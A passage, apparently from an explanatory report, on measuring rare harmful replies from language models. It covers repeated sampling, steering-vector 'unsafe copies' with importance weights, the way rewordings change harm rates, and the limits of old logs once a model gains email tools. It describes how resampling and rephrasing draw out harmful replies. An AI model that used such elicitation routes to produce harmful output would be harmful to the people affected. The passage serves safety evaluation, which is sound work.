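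Both approaches did better than ordinary sampling, and searching generally did better than extrapolation. The version that recombines internal states assumes the two parts are independent. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that the method ensures only that they are uncorrelated, a weaker condition, so the estimate can be biased. A harmful reply is also much harder to define than a single token, and nobody can write down the exact distribution of real users' messages.

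In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five larger models 313 ordinary harmful requests, without any tricks to get around refusals. In a single attempt with randomness switched off, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 random attempts at each, it had given at least one harmful reply to 74%.

To avoid so many attempts, the researchers made an unsafe copy of each model by adding a vector to its internal states, which made it more willing to comply. They sampled replies from the copy and used importance weights to estimate how often the original would give harmful replies. Suppose the copy gives harmful replies 20% of the time and the original does so once in 10,000 attempts. About 100 of 500 replies from the copy would be harmful, with an average weight of 0.0005, which gives the correct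 estimate of 1 in 10,000. If the researchers sampled 500 replies from the original instead, they would find no harmful ones about 95% of the time.

Such weights work badly on old logs, but here the researchers could choose the model that produced the replies. They mixed some of the original model's token probabilities into the unsafe copy's and used the unsafe copy only for the start of each reply. Later tokens had the same probability under both models, so they did not affect the weight. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

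The estimates for individual requests were very sensitive to wording. Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of giving a harmful reply to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about 1 in 8 million, but it was 28% for one of 25 harmless-looking rewordings. A developer who tests one wording of an old request may therefore learn little about how the model will reply to the next user who asks the same thing in different words.

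Angell and colleagues could use a test set to predict the highest probability of harm among unseen requests. But they split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same question probably appeared in both the test set and the unseen requests, which made the task easier than predicting harm on new topics. The method also requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge, and the experiments covered only single exchanges with fairly small models that don't reason before answering.

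*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates the probability of severe resource consumption in ten open-weight models and two frontier models. The estimates varied substantially with both the model and the distribution of prompts. All of these methods can measure a small probability more precisely, but the developer still has to know which prompts the new model will receive.

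### Abilities and tools the old model lacked

Old records are least useful when the new version can do something that its predecessor couldn't. Suppose the old model could only write text, while the new one can also send emails, and people will use email in 2% of conversations. The old model had a million conversations without a failure, and the developer assumes that the new model behaves identically whenever email isn't involved. The upper limit for that 98% of use is still about 3 failures per million. The old record provides no limit for the other 2%, so the new model's total failure rate could be as high as about 2%, or 20,000 per million.

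Better estimation doesn't solve this. In the old setting, no query could make the model send a confidential file to the wrong person, so there are no high elicitation probabilities to extrapolate from. Wu and Hilton's methods need a distribution of inputs, and the old conversations contain no inboxes or contact lists. An unsafe copy may be more willing to leak the file but can't send it without an email tool. A developer can apply all three ideas to the new model in a simulated email system, but someone has to invent the tasks and guess how often each will occur.

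A new ability can cause the same problem without a new tool. If the old model could not program well enough to write working malware, its users may have stopped asking for it, and its failed attempts may have counted as harmless. Replaying those requests on the new model would show whether it can fulfil them, but not what else people will ask for once they learn that it can.

The developer needs new evidence about the new part, but not necessarily a million new conversations. In the email example, 20,000 failure-free conversations that use email would put the failure rate in such conversations below 150 per million. Since they make up 2% of all use, they would add at most 3 per million to the overall failure rate. This works only if the 20,000 conversations resemble how people will use email after release, so a small, closely monitored release is probably a better source than tasks the developer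 has made up.
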